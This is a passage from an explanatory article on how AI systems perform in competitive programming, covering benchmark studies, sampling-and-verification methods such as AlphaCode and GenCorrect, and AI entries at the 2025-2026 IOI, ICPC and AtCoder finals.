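Hadhoud and colleagues found that coding was still a serious obstacle, although it was a relative strength of o3-mini in the comparison of failed submissions. Both findings can be true because a model may make fewer coding mistakes than a person with the same rating and still fail to turn many correct ideas into working programs.

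*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* tried to locate failures by type of algorithm. It tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 older Codeforces problems, 15 for each combination of seven topics and three difficulty levels. The models wrote Python, either directly or after setting out a plan and a proof. Planning first lowered GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 36.8% and left Claude's almost unchanged (62.2% to 63.5%).

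With planning, GPT-4o scored lowest on greedy problems, at 28.9%, which fits the pattern of weakness on observation-heavy problems. But Claude scored 64.4% on greedy problems and 60.0% on dynamic programming. All of Claude's topic scores were between 60% and 69%, and with 45 problems per topic, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Its scores varied much more with difficulty, from 91.4% on easy problems to 28.6% on hard ones.

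Most of the rejected programs gave wrong answers, which the study takes as a sign that the models lacked the right algorithm. But a small coding mistake can also produce a wrong answer. The tests were weak, with at most three public examples per problem, so some faulty or slow programs must have passed. A limit on output length also cut off some of Claude's longer answers, which may explain part of the rise in its compile errors from 9 to 31 when it had to plan first.

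The choice of Python also matters. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on a Chinese model, compares programming languages on 53 Codeforces problems. Gemini 3 Pro solved 83.5% of them in C++, 81.6% in Java and 74.1% in Python. The problems require the same ideas in every language, so the gap of about 9 points between C++ and Python must come from writing the program or from how fast it runs.

### What a human rating predicts for a model

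Human difficulty ratings are, on average, a good guide to which problems are harder for models. In every study here that grouped problems by difficulty, models did worse on the harder groups.

A model's overall rating is a poor guide to its chance of solving a particular problem. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1838 on Codeforces' educational rounds, which favour textbook methods, and 1402 on Division 1 rounds, which call for more original ideas. A rating of 1838 implies a 41% chance of solving a problem rated 1900, while a rating of 1402 implies a 5% chance. People's results varied less from topic to topic, so a single rating is a better guide for people than for models.

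A problem's human rating also partly reflects contestants who ran out of time or skipped a long statement. Time pressure and long statements are unlikely to affect a model in the same way, but a model with a single attempt and no way to run its code cannot catch mistakes that a person would find in a minute.

The usual difficulty labels no longer predict much about whether the best models will solve a problem. *PerfArena* (2026) tested 13 models in November 2026 on 99 LeetCode problems in seven programming languages. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% of the easy and medium problems and 99% of the hard ones, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini fell from 99% on easy problems to 73% on hard ones. Topic still affected both models' scores. Every model scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on number theory, with scores ranging from 90% for GPT-6 Astra to 24% for GPT-5.4-mini, although the set had only three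 such problems.

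## Why contest solutions are easy to search for and to train on

A contest solution can be easy to find in three ways. A solver can look it up if an archive holds the same problem, as CodeChef did with "Legs". The solution can be obvious to anyone who knows the trick, like the running totals in the problem about the shop's takings. Or a machine can search for it by writing many candidate programs and checking each until one passes.

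Search can find a solution without a hint or an archive of past problems. Even when a new problem baffles nearly every contestant, its solution can be easy to find by search, as long as about one in a few thousand attempts produces a correct program and the machine can recognise it.

### Four premises

The argument that contest problems suit automated search and training has four premises:

- A correct solution exists, because the setter has written one.
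- The solution is a short program.
- A strong contestant can find it within the hours of a contest.
- The judge can check any attempt quickly and cheaply.

If all four conditions hold, a machine can make a huge number of attempts, keep the ones that pass and learn from them. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The best tasks for training have an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, runs on many solutions at once, rarely makes mistakes and can rank solutions by quality. Contest problems do well on nearly all of these criteria, though only some contests give partial credit. Organisers also do most of the checking work in advance by preparing tests, and running code on them is much faster than reading it for mistakes.

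The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly argued that a machine can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Quick checking makes contest solutions easy to search for and to train on only if the solver has a reasonable chance of proposing a correct program. A login page checks a password instantly, but nobody can guess a random password of twenty characters, because a near miss gets the same response as any other wrong guess.

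Every contest problem has a solution, so a solver who fails can keep looking without worrying that the task is impossible. Bradford (2026) reports in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* that some people dismiss AI's success at mathematics contests because setters design the problems to be solvable with techniques that a keen secondary-school pupil would know. Bradford, who is such a pupil, disagrees. AI solutions often take unexpected routes, and GPT-6 took about three minutes to find a cleaner solution to a problem that Bradford had invented and taken forty minutes to solve. Even when solvers know that a solution exists, they still have to work out where to look.

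A contest program rarely runs to more than a few hundred lines. DeepMind's 2022 system AlphaCode could write at most 768 tokens per program, each a short piece of text from a vocabulary of 8,000. But there are about 10^3000 sequences of that length, and Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that changing one character can completely alter what a program does. Blind search would be hopeless, but a language model makes search feasible by concentrating its attempts on plausible programs.

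The premise about time is the weakest, because sometimes no contestant finds a full solution. According to IOI statistics, none of about 283 contestants in 2008 fully solved "Pyramid Base", and one solved "Fish", on which the average score was 3 out of 100; in 2012, only two of about 314 fully solved "Pebbling Odometer".

Even good contestants sometimes fail to find a solution in time, but the problems they miss still have short solutions and a judge that can mark any attempt. Their difficulty lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, a search needs about ten thousand times as many attempts, which may exceed the budget. Some contest problems can therefore be out of reach for a given model and budget, but this does not show that they are a different kind of problem.

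Running a contest's judge takes little computation, but the IOI sets a limit of 50 submissions and the ICPC imposes time penalties, so solvers have to choose what to submit. Training has no such restrictions, and developers can run millions of programs on the tests of old problems.

Incorrect programs can pass those tests, especially in the copies that researchers collect. Li and colleagues inspected programs that had passed the tests in several collections, one program for each of 50 problems. In APPS, an older collection, 60% of the programs were incorrect. In their own collection, CodeContests, 62% were incorrect until they generated more tests and removed poorly tested problems. That reduced the share to 4%, although another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow.

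Searching through many programs makes it more serious when tests accept incorrect ones. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are correct and the tests wrongly accept 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 programs, 100 correct ones and 198 incorrect ones pass, so a program that passes has about a one in three chance of being correct. If only 0.1% of the programs are correct, that chance falls below 5%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends remeasuring a checker's error rate whenever the model that generates the answers changes.

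### How many attempts a search needs

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For a success rate of 1%, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one correct program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 230 | 90% |
| 459 | 99% |

Under the Codeforces formula, a solver would need about 1,600 more rating points to raise the chance of solving this problem from 1% to 99%. Making 459 attempts with a perfect check and no penalties has the same effect. Without a check, the solver would have to pick one of the 459 programs at random, and the chance of success would again be 1%.

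Test-time compute is the computation spent on a problem while solving it. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much it could improve weak models' results. They had Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, write 10,000 programs for each problem in CodeContests. A single attempt solved 0.02% of the problems on average, but at least one of the 10,000 attempts was correct for 7.1% of them.

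That is a more than 300-fold increase, but by the formula, 10,000 attempts would have solved about 86% of the problems if each had a success rate of 0.02%. Gemma's successes must have been concentrated on a few problems, with a far lower chance of success, perhaps zero, on most of the rest. More attempts help only when a model has some chance of producing a correct solution. Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved nothing in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that their training data contained too little code.

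Brown and colleagues also tested what happens without a reliable check, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics questions. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They then tried to pick out the right answer by majority vote or with a model that scores answers. The largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. On contest problems, running the tests would find many of the rare correct answers that a vote misses.

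### AlphaCode: sampling, filtering and clustering

AlphaCode relied on producing a very large number of programs and choosing among them. Li and colleagues first trained it on 715 GB of code from GitHub, then on about 13,000 contest problems with human solutions. Given a new problem, it worked in four steps:

1. The model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. To make them more varied, the researchers gave it random topic labels and difficulty ratings.
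2. The system ran each program on the examples in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of the total. On about 10% of problems, no program passed.
3. A second model invented further test inputs. The system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs on all of them, since these probably used equivalent methods.
4. The system submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

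The invented inputs came without correct answers, so they could not show which group was right. But correct programs tended to end up in large groups because they give the same outputs, while programs can be wrong in many different ways.

In simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests from December 2021, AlphaCode finished on average in the top 54.3%. Its estimated rating was 1238, higher than that of 72% of users who had competed in the previous six months. Without the limit of ten submissions, it reached the top 48.8%, but needed an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4.

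AlphaCode did not succeed by copying whole solutions. All of its training data predated the test problems, and Li and colleagues found that copying full solutions from that data would have solved none of their validation problems. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022), Lertbanjongngam, Chinthanet and colleagues compared AlphaCode's programs with human ones and found an average similarity of 0.56 to the closest human program. Four programs were identical to human code, but all four were for easy problems, where there may be only one natural way to write the answer.

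Sampling more programs brought diminishing returns. With a limit of ten submissions per problem, AlphaCode's best version solved 21.0% of the validation problems when choosing from 1,000 programs, 26.2% from 10,000, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. Each gain of a few percentage points required ten times as much computation. Larger models gained more from each tenfold increase, so improving the model was more promising than sampling ten million programs. According to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), AlphaCode 2 used a similar approach with better components, solved nearly twice as many problems and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces.

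### Training on passed tests: o1 and o3

Developers can also use the judge to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward for each success, and training makes the outputs that earned rewards more likely. For contest problems, the reward can be 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, an Nvidia study from September 2026, describes one such procedure. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem, and the training software compares each result with the average of the other 15. If four attempts pass, each passing attempt scores 1 − 3/15, or 0.8, and each failure scores 0 − 4/15, or about −0.27. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, every score is zero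 and the problem contributes nothing to training. When the model's success rate on a problem is 1%, all 16 attempts fail about 85% of the time. This kind of training therefore works best on problems that the model solves sometimes but not always.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, to find its mistakes and to try another approach when one fails. The model also learned to run code while it worked. OpenAI tested it on Division 1 contests held after its training cutoff. GPT-4o was rated 808 on these contests, the early version o1-preview 1258, and o1 1673. OpenAI describes the training only in outline, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from contest problems.

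For the 2024 IOI, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and added a search procedure similar to AlphaCode's. The resulting system, o1-ioi, treated each subtask as a separate problem and wrote 10,000 programs for it. It then generated 256 test inputs, grouped the programs by their outputs and ranked the groups, partly with a scoring model. Once it had solved an easy subtask, it used that solution to check programs for harder subtasks, rejecting any that gave different answers on the easy inputs.

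OpenAI's o1-ioi competed under the contestants' time limit, with 50 submissions per problem, and scored 213 out of 600, close to the median. If it had chosen its submissions at random, it would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. The system had already generated many of the programs it needed for the higher score, but could not identify them in 50 submissions.

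OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with much less help. OpenAI sampled 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. The test was retrospective, but OpenAI reports that the contest took place after the model's training cutoff and that a search of the training data found none of the contest problems.

During training, o3 learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program alongside the fast one and comparing their answers on small inputs. For the shop's takings, it would add up the days one by one for a list of five numbers and check that the running totals give the same result. The slow program would exceed the judge's time limit, but it makes a good test of the fast one. OpenAI concludes that such checks replaced the hand-designed search procedure used for o1-ioi. Comparing the two models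 doesn't show how much the checks contributed on their own, because o3 also had far more training.

### Generating, testing and refining

AlphaCode and o1-ioi wrote all their programs before seeing any verdicts. A system can instead submit a few programs, study the results and write better ones. The IOI is well suited to this because, under IOI 2026's *contest rules*, contestants see their score on every subtask after each submission. The final score for a task is the sum of the best scores on each subtask, even if these come from different programs. If one program scores 30 and 10 on two subtasks and another scores 0 and 40, the contestant gets 70.

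*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), another Nvidia project, used this feedback with a fairly small model of 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It wrote 20 programs in each of up to 50 rounds and scored 343.37 on IOI 2025, enough for a silver medal. It did especially well on "Triples", part of which asks for a construction that contestants can improve step by step, scoring 90.37 compared with 75.29 for the OpenAI model that scored at gold level overall. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, scored 439.28 with at most 2,000 programs per task, about one point above the gold threshold, and 507.66 with up to 5,000.

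These totals combine the effects of training, sampling and feedback. The September 2026 study separates them better.

### What each stage added at IOI 2025

The Nvidia researchers collected 22,000 contest problems with tests and trained two models. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion for each token.

The first stage was imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote 1.2 million worked solutions, and Nano-CC learned to produce similar ones. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 2,847 problems. Finally, the researchers added a refinement loop called GenCorrect, which has up to five rounds:

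1. The model writes up to 200 programs.
2. The system groups them by the similarity of their code and picks ten that differ from one another, without knowing their scores.
3. The judge scores those ten on each subtask.
4. The next round's instructions include the best score so far on every subtask and several earlier programs. They tell the model to choose one unsolved subtask and concentrate on it.

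Five rounds of ten use exactly the 50 submissions that the IOI allows. The results for Nano-CC were:

| Stage | IOI 2025, out of 600 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 130 | 16.9% | 17.6% |
| After imitation, one attempt | 280 | 47.3% | 70.7% |
| After reinforcement learning, one attempt | 291 | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| With GenCorrect | 468 | 78% | not reported |

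The gold threshold at IOI 2025 was 438.3. Training added 161 points, nearly all of it through imitation, and GenCorrect added another 177.

Repeated attempts added more points after training than before it. When the judge scored 200 attempts per problem instead of one and counted the best result on each subtask, the original model's score rose from 130 to 272 points and the trained model's from 291 to 461. The original model with 200 attempts scored slightly lower than the trained model with one.

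GenCorrect scored 468 points with 50 submissions, close to the 461 points from 200 scored attempts. Nano-CC had 360.6 points after the first round of ten submissions, and the next four rounds added 107.6. Some of that gain probably came from the 40 extra submissions rather than the feedback. The type of feedback also seems to matter. On ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects, Nano-CC went from 8.6 to 9.4 solved problems out of 12 and soon stopped improving.

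Reinforcement learning added only 11 points, which seems to count against the idea that training is easy when checking a solution takes little compute. Without the imitation stage, it raised the original model's score from 130 to about 149 in 30 steps. The researchers suggest that the reward carried too little information, because an attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and receive only a single 1 or 0 at the end. But the worked solutions used for imitation came from a model that had probably learned from passed tests itself. If so, Nano-CC gained much of the benefit of such training indirectly, by imitating those solutions.

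The larger model, Ultra-CC, gained less from imitation. One round of imitation raised its score from 273 points to 304, with no reinforcement learning on contest problems. It gained more from GenCorrect, reaching 502. It went from 17 points behind Nano-CC after the first round of GenCorrect to 34 points ahead after the fifth, so it seems to have made better use of the judge's feedback.

These IOI 2025 scores may partly reflect familiarity with the problems. The researchers removed the test problems from their own training data, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash dates from 2026 and could have been trained on them. The comparison between stages is still useful because sampling and refinement raised the scores of a model whose training was already complete.

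### The live run at IOI 2026

The researchers then prepared Ultra-CC for a prospective evaluation, a test in which the system is fixed before the problems exist in public. They used IOI 2025 for practice and made three main changes:

- They switched to a better source of worked solutions, the model GLM-5.2. This raised Ultra-CC's average for a single attempt at IOI 2025 from 50.7% to 59.4% of the points.
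- They stored the model's numbers less precisely. The average fell to 52.8%, but the model wrote 3.7 times as fast, which left time for many more attempts.
- They enlarged the last round from 200 programs to 1,000. The model also wrote test inputs and a scoring script, which the system used to choose the final ten submissions. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, had developed the selection method on which this was based.

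Ultra-CC attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best of nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also reports.

Given the timing, Ultra-CC cannot have trained on these problems or their editorials, though some of the problems may have resembled older ones. The entry was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

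After the contest, the researchers ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the same problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Ultra-CC's lead over the best contestant therefore did not depend on one lucky run, although the lowest of the five scores was just short of Xu's. The live result was within this range, so it is not clear that the special last round helped.

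Ultra-CC had far more computation than the contestants. At its peak, the live run used 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the procedure allowed up to 1,800 programs for each problem. At the average length measured on IOI 2025, 1,800 programs amount to about 150 million tokens of reasoning and code. The model needed this search to do so well. A single attempt at IOI 2025 by the faster version used in the live run scored about 317 points, well below that year's gold threshold.

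## New problems at the finals of 2025 and 2026

The problems of a major final are secret until it begins. An AI system that enters during the contest cannot have trained on their statements, editorials or accepted programs, and without internet access it cannot look anything up. Any familiarity has to come from older problems. OpenAI and Google entered systems in several finals in 2025 and 2026:

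| Final | Contest time | AI entry | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic, 2025 | 10 hours | OpenAI | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| IOI, 2025 | 5 hours a day | OpenAI | sixth place | first place |
| ICPC, 2025 | 5 hours | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| ICPC, 2025 | 5 hours | Google | 10 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder heuristic, 2026 | two days | OpenAI | first place | second place |
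| AtCoder algorithm, 2026 | 7 hours | OpenAI | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

By early December 2026, no company seems to have published an AI result for that year's ICPC finals.

### The IOI and the ICPC in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI's o1-ioi, which had special training and a hand-designed search procedure, placed in the 49th percentile at the IOI, just short of a bronze medal. OpenAI entered a simpler system in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), it ranked behind only five of the 330 contestants. It competed in an online track with the same time limit and 50-submission cap as the contestants.

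OpenAI used several general reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the event. The strongest had recently reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI used another model and a simple rule to choose which programs to submit. The search procedure was much simpler than before, so most of the improvement probably came from the models. But a general model's training can still include thousands of older contest problems.

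The ICPC World Finals took place in Baku on 4 September 2025, with 139 teams and 12 problems. According to the ICPC (2025) scoreboard, St. Petersburg State University won with 11 problems solved in 21 submissions, and the University of Tokyo came second with 10 solved in 11 submissions. The problems varied widely in difficulty. All but one team solved Problem D, while only two solved Problem G, both in the last half hour. Nobody solved Problem C, for which four teams submitted one program each.

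OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that the system received the problems in the usual PDF format, had five hours and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. GPT-5 and an unreleased reasoning model both wrote programs, and the unreleased model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and the judge accepted the first submission for each. The unreleased model solved the last one on its ninth submission. The system made 20 submissions, one fewer than the winning team. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the models could run their own code but had no internet access.

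*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It competed online under ICPC rules and started ten minutes after the teams. Several copies of the model proposed solutions, ran them on tests and improved them using what all the copies had tried. Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time was 677 minutes, compared with 1,116 for Tokyo, which also solved ten problems, so Gemini would have come second.

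However, Tokyo's team made fewer mistakes. It had only one program rejected, whereas Gemini used 17 submissions for its ten problems, according to a user in a Codeforces discussion that jonathanirvings (2025) started.

Google also tested a similar version of Gemini on the 2023 and 2024 ICPC finals, and it again reached the gold-medal standard. Those problems had been public for a year or more, so the results are weaker evidence of skill on new problems.

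### The problem that no team solved

In Problem C, a network of ducts carries liquid to several reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to find the settings that fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many settings, so a program cannot try them all.

Gemini's solution starts by giving each reservoir a priority, a number for how much its flow should count. One can take the priorities to add up to 1. The weighted flow is then the sum of each reservoir's flow times its priority. By the minimax theorem, a result from game theory,

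best possible slowest flow = minimum, over all priorities, of the largest weighted flow

Suppose a pump feeds two reservoirs of equal size. Sending all the liquid to the first fills it at 6 litres a minute, and sending it all to the second fills that at 3. The best setting sends a third of the liquid to the first reservoir and the rest to the second, so that both fill at 2 litres a minute. If the first reservoir has priority w and the second 1 − w, the largest weighted flow is the greater of 6w and 3(1 − w). Its minimum is also 2, at w = 1/3.

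This makes the problem easier because, once the priorities are fixed, no duct needs to be partly open. The best choice at each junction is to send all the liquid where it counts for most, and dynamic programming can find that choice. The program then has to find the right priorities. As a priority changes, the largest weighted flow forms a bowl-shaped curve. A ternary search finds the bottom by comparing two points on the curve, discarding the part beyond the higher one and repeating. With several priorities, Gemini put one such search inside another.

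Gemini solved Problem C within the first half hour but failed on two problems that human teams did solve. OpenAI's system needed nine submissions for its hardest problem, which was probably not Problem C, because a user in the Codeforces discussion mentions OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 could solve C. If the systems had simply been stronger versions of the human teams, they should have had the most trouble with Problem C.

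### The heuristic finals

Algorithm problems have a correct answer, which may be the same as an older problem's, while heuristic problems have no known best answer. Suppose the task is to plan a short route for a van that must visit 1,000 addresses. Any order of visits is valid, and shorter routes score higher. A standard method is to start with some route, make small random changes and keep those that shorten it. The program occasionally accepts a longer route to avoid getting stuck. Every finalist can learn this method from write-ups of past contests, so the ranking depends on which changes each program tries, how fast it can evaluate them and which features of the particular problem it exploits.

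A memorised answer would not help, because the final scores come from inputs that the contestants have not seen. The scores also have no obvious maximum, so a ceiling effect is less likely.

In July 2025 the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo included an exhibition match called "Humans vs AI", with OpenAI as both sponsor and competitor (AtCoder, 2025). The match was part of the heuristic final, which lasted ten hours. Contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions, so each could make about 120. OpenAI entered a custom reasoning model similar to o3, according to PC Gamer's *Humanity has prevailed (for now!) says former OpenAI employee admitting he's barely* (2025).

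The model worked without human help throughout the contest. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that it started strongly, briefly lost the lead and regained it, but Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, overtook it at the last moment. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 for Psyho and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of about 9.5%. The model beat the other 11 human finalists.

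An agent entered by Sakana AI, a Japanese company, later won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, finishing ahead of 804 people. The agent combined several leading models and found an algorithm that did better than the solution the problem's setters had intended. This is especially good evidence that it wasn't recalling a known solution, since even a solver who knew the setters' solution would have scored less.

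OpenAI returned to the AtCoder finals in 2026. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), a person who finished first and beat the AI would have received 600,000 yen on top of the million-yen first prize. The organisers chose a problem they hoped would favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), but OpenAI's system won easily. Psyho guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

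Heuristic contests still suit a machine in one respect, because it can generate its own inputs, run a program on them and check at once whether a change has raised the score. Every attempt gives useful feedback, not just a rare success. The 2026 win is strong evidence that the system did not look up answers, but it does not show how much the system's success depended on the number of ideas it could try.

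### The algorithm final of 2026

According to Understanding AI, OpenAI's 2025 models were not good enough to compete in AtCoder's algorithm final. A year later, an OpenAI system entered the algorithm final too, the day after the heuristic contest ended.

The organisers had made the 2026 set harder. The most valuable problem in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) was worth 2,000 points, and contestants had five hours. In 2026, two of the five problems were worth 2,500 points each, and contestants had seven hours. Contestants received a verdict on each submission during the contest. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), finalists with equal points were ranked by the time they took to reach their score, plus five minutes for each incorrect attempt.

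The 12 human finalists had AtCoder ratings from 3019 to 3797. Their profiles in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026) show how hard they expected the problems to be. The contestant peti1234 hoped "to reach a positive score", and Kevin090228 wanted to solve at least one problem. The second-highest-rated finalist, ksun48 (3670), hoped to "Lose gracefully to LLMs".

OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly. It then made several failed attempts at D and E, the two problems worth 2,500 points. After two hours it had solved neither, and no human contestant had solved more than one problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), it solved D after about three hours and E later in the contest, for a perfect score of 8,300 points.

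The best human score was tour1st's 4,300. Despite the similar name, tour1st is a different person from tourist, the top-rated finalist. The goal in tour1st's profile was to "Reach Top 11".

The Decoder reports that no person solved C or E, and Understanding AI also says there were two problems that no human finalist solved. The scores are consistent with this. The only way tour1st could have scored 4,300 points is by solving A, B and one of the problems worth 2,500, which rules out C. If nobody solved E, tour1st's third problem must have been D.

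As at the ICPC, the system and the people found different problems hard. The system quickly solved Problem C, which was worth only 1,500 points, but no one else solved it. At least one person solved Problem D, which took the system about three hours.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, had expected the system to solve all five problems, but was still surprised by how the contest went. In tests on earlier AtCoder contests, the system had usually finished in under an hour. Problems D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. Minaiev said OpenAI's system from six months earlier would have failed on most of the five problems.

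### How much older problems could have helped

A new contest problem can still repeat an older one by accident. Deng and colleagues searched for matches to the 12 problems of a Chinese university contest in 2025 and found them for six. If the ICPC finals had contained as many repeats, and a system had solved only those, it would have solved six problems. The human teams that solved six finished between 65th and 88th, so finding and using repeats would not have been enough to win, even on this generous assumption.

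A similar problem helps a solver much less than a full solution does. When Deng and colleagues gave three language models similar older problems, the models' scores rose by the equivalent of only 12 to 37 Codeforces rating points. These figures understate the total value of familiarity because they leave out what the models had already learned from similar problems in training. But they suggest that a similar problem alone would not be enough for a weak solver to succeed in a final.

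The human results provide some further evidence, because the AtCoder finalists have solved a huge number of old problems and one of them might have recognised a well-known duplicate of C or E if one existed. This evidence is limited because even experts miss repeats, as the setter in tfg's example did.

The slow progress on D is also evidence against simple recall. A system that had memorized the solution would probably have produced it in minutes, as it may have done on easier problems. Psyho, who followed the contest online, observed that AI used to either find a solution quickly or make no progress, and that this is no longer the case. But the delay could also come from a large search, since a rare correct program may take hours to find.

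All these systems had certainly learned many of the methods they needed. Gemini's solution to Problem C combined the minimax theorem, dynamic programming and ternary search, all of which a strong contestant could have learned from a textbook. But 139 teams failed to solve the problem, so knowing the methods was not enough. A solver also had to see that priorities would turn an infinite set of choices into a manageable one, and then combine the methods.

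A model may have seen this combination in another field, such as economics or engineering, and nobody outside the companies can search the training data to check. But people also learn combinations of ideas from earlier work, and nobody would normally dismiss a contestant's solution for that reason. A model's broader training gives it an advantage, but it still has to recognise which idea applies to a problem with a new story and new conditions.

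Psyho says the problems in AtCoder's onsite algorithm contests require a lot of thought but relatively little code. They resemble the observation-heavy problems on which the models tested in *LiveCodeBench Pro* did worst. A perfect score on five of them is therefore better evidence of skill beyond recall than the same score on problems that require standard data structures.

Familiarity with methods probably contributed to every result in these finals. Prior knowledge of particular solutions is a much less plausible explanation, and it cannot explain the heuristic results.

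### The role of computation

People and machines had the same time limits but different resources. Several users in the Codeforces discussion tried to explain the odd order in which OpenAI's system had solved the problems, and one suggested that a separate copy had worked on each problem. Another asked how many programs the models had written and whether they had tested them before submitting. OpenAI has since confirmed that the models could test their code, but neither OpenAI nor Google seems to have published how many programs their models wrote or how much computation they used.

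Some users also objected that the two companies competed under different conditions. Google's system used an online version of the contest, while OpenAI's sent programs through a special test environment connected to the local judge. One user quoted a statement that OpenAI was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and suspected that this gave it an advantage over Google. If OpenAI had more computation available, its lead of 12 problems to 10 may not reflect a difference between the models.

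OpenAI described its 2026 AtCoder entry as a model with a small piece of software for increasing test-time compute. Suppose each program such a system writes has a one in a thousand chance of being correct, whatever the problem, and the system can recognise a correct program. With 500 programs per problem, it would solve all five problems less than 1% of the time. With 5,000, it would do so 97% of the time. The same model could therefore get a perfect score or a poor one, depending on how many programs it can generate.

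A large budget is of little use if a system cannot tell which of its programs are correct. At the ICPC, OpenAI's system solved 11 of the 12 problems with its first submission and the other with its ninth. A rejection there does not identify the test that the program failed, so the system must have done most of the checking itself.

Whether to count the computation as part of the skill depends on what one wants to compare. The finals show what a whole system can do in a fixed number of hours, but not whether its model would beat the same people with one attempt at each problem, or with a budget equal to the cost of employing them for the day. Psyho's estimate for the heuristic final is ambiguous in the same way. If people could match the system's score with a few more days of work, part of its advantage was speed.

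Outside researchers could measure how much the budget mattered by running GPT-5.6 on the AtCoder problems without internet access, with one attempt, then a hundred, then ten thousand, to see roughly how many attempts each problem needs. Minaiev compared the model in the 2026 system to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was due to release that same week. GPT-5.6 was presumably almost finished before the problems became public. A newer model would be less suitable, because its training data might include the solutions.

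### One style of puzzle

After the 2025 ICPC finals, a user on Codeforces suggested that OpenAI had beaten every team because the style of ICPC problems suits AI. OpenAI's other results that year fit this explanation, since its entries finished behind five people at the IOI and one in the AtCoder heuristic final. It had no entry in the algorithm final. These entries used different models and probably different amounts of computation, so the style of the problems is only one possible reason for the differences.

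By 2026, the choice of contest mattered much less. OpenAI won both AtCoder divisions, and the Nvidia system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* outscored the best human contestant at the IOI. These contests include problems solved by short programs that depend on a single idea, olympiad tasks with partial credit and an open-ended problem that takes two days, so the results are hard to attribute to one style of question that suits AI systems.

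In all of these finals, the setter still provided a complete description of the task, the solver worked alone or in a small team, and a program scored the result, even in the heuristic final, which did not require a single correct answer. None of the finals required the solver to decide which problem was worth solving, or to work without a reliable way of telling a better answer from a worse one.

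## Ratings of models, and ratings of people when models take part

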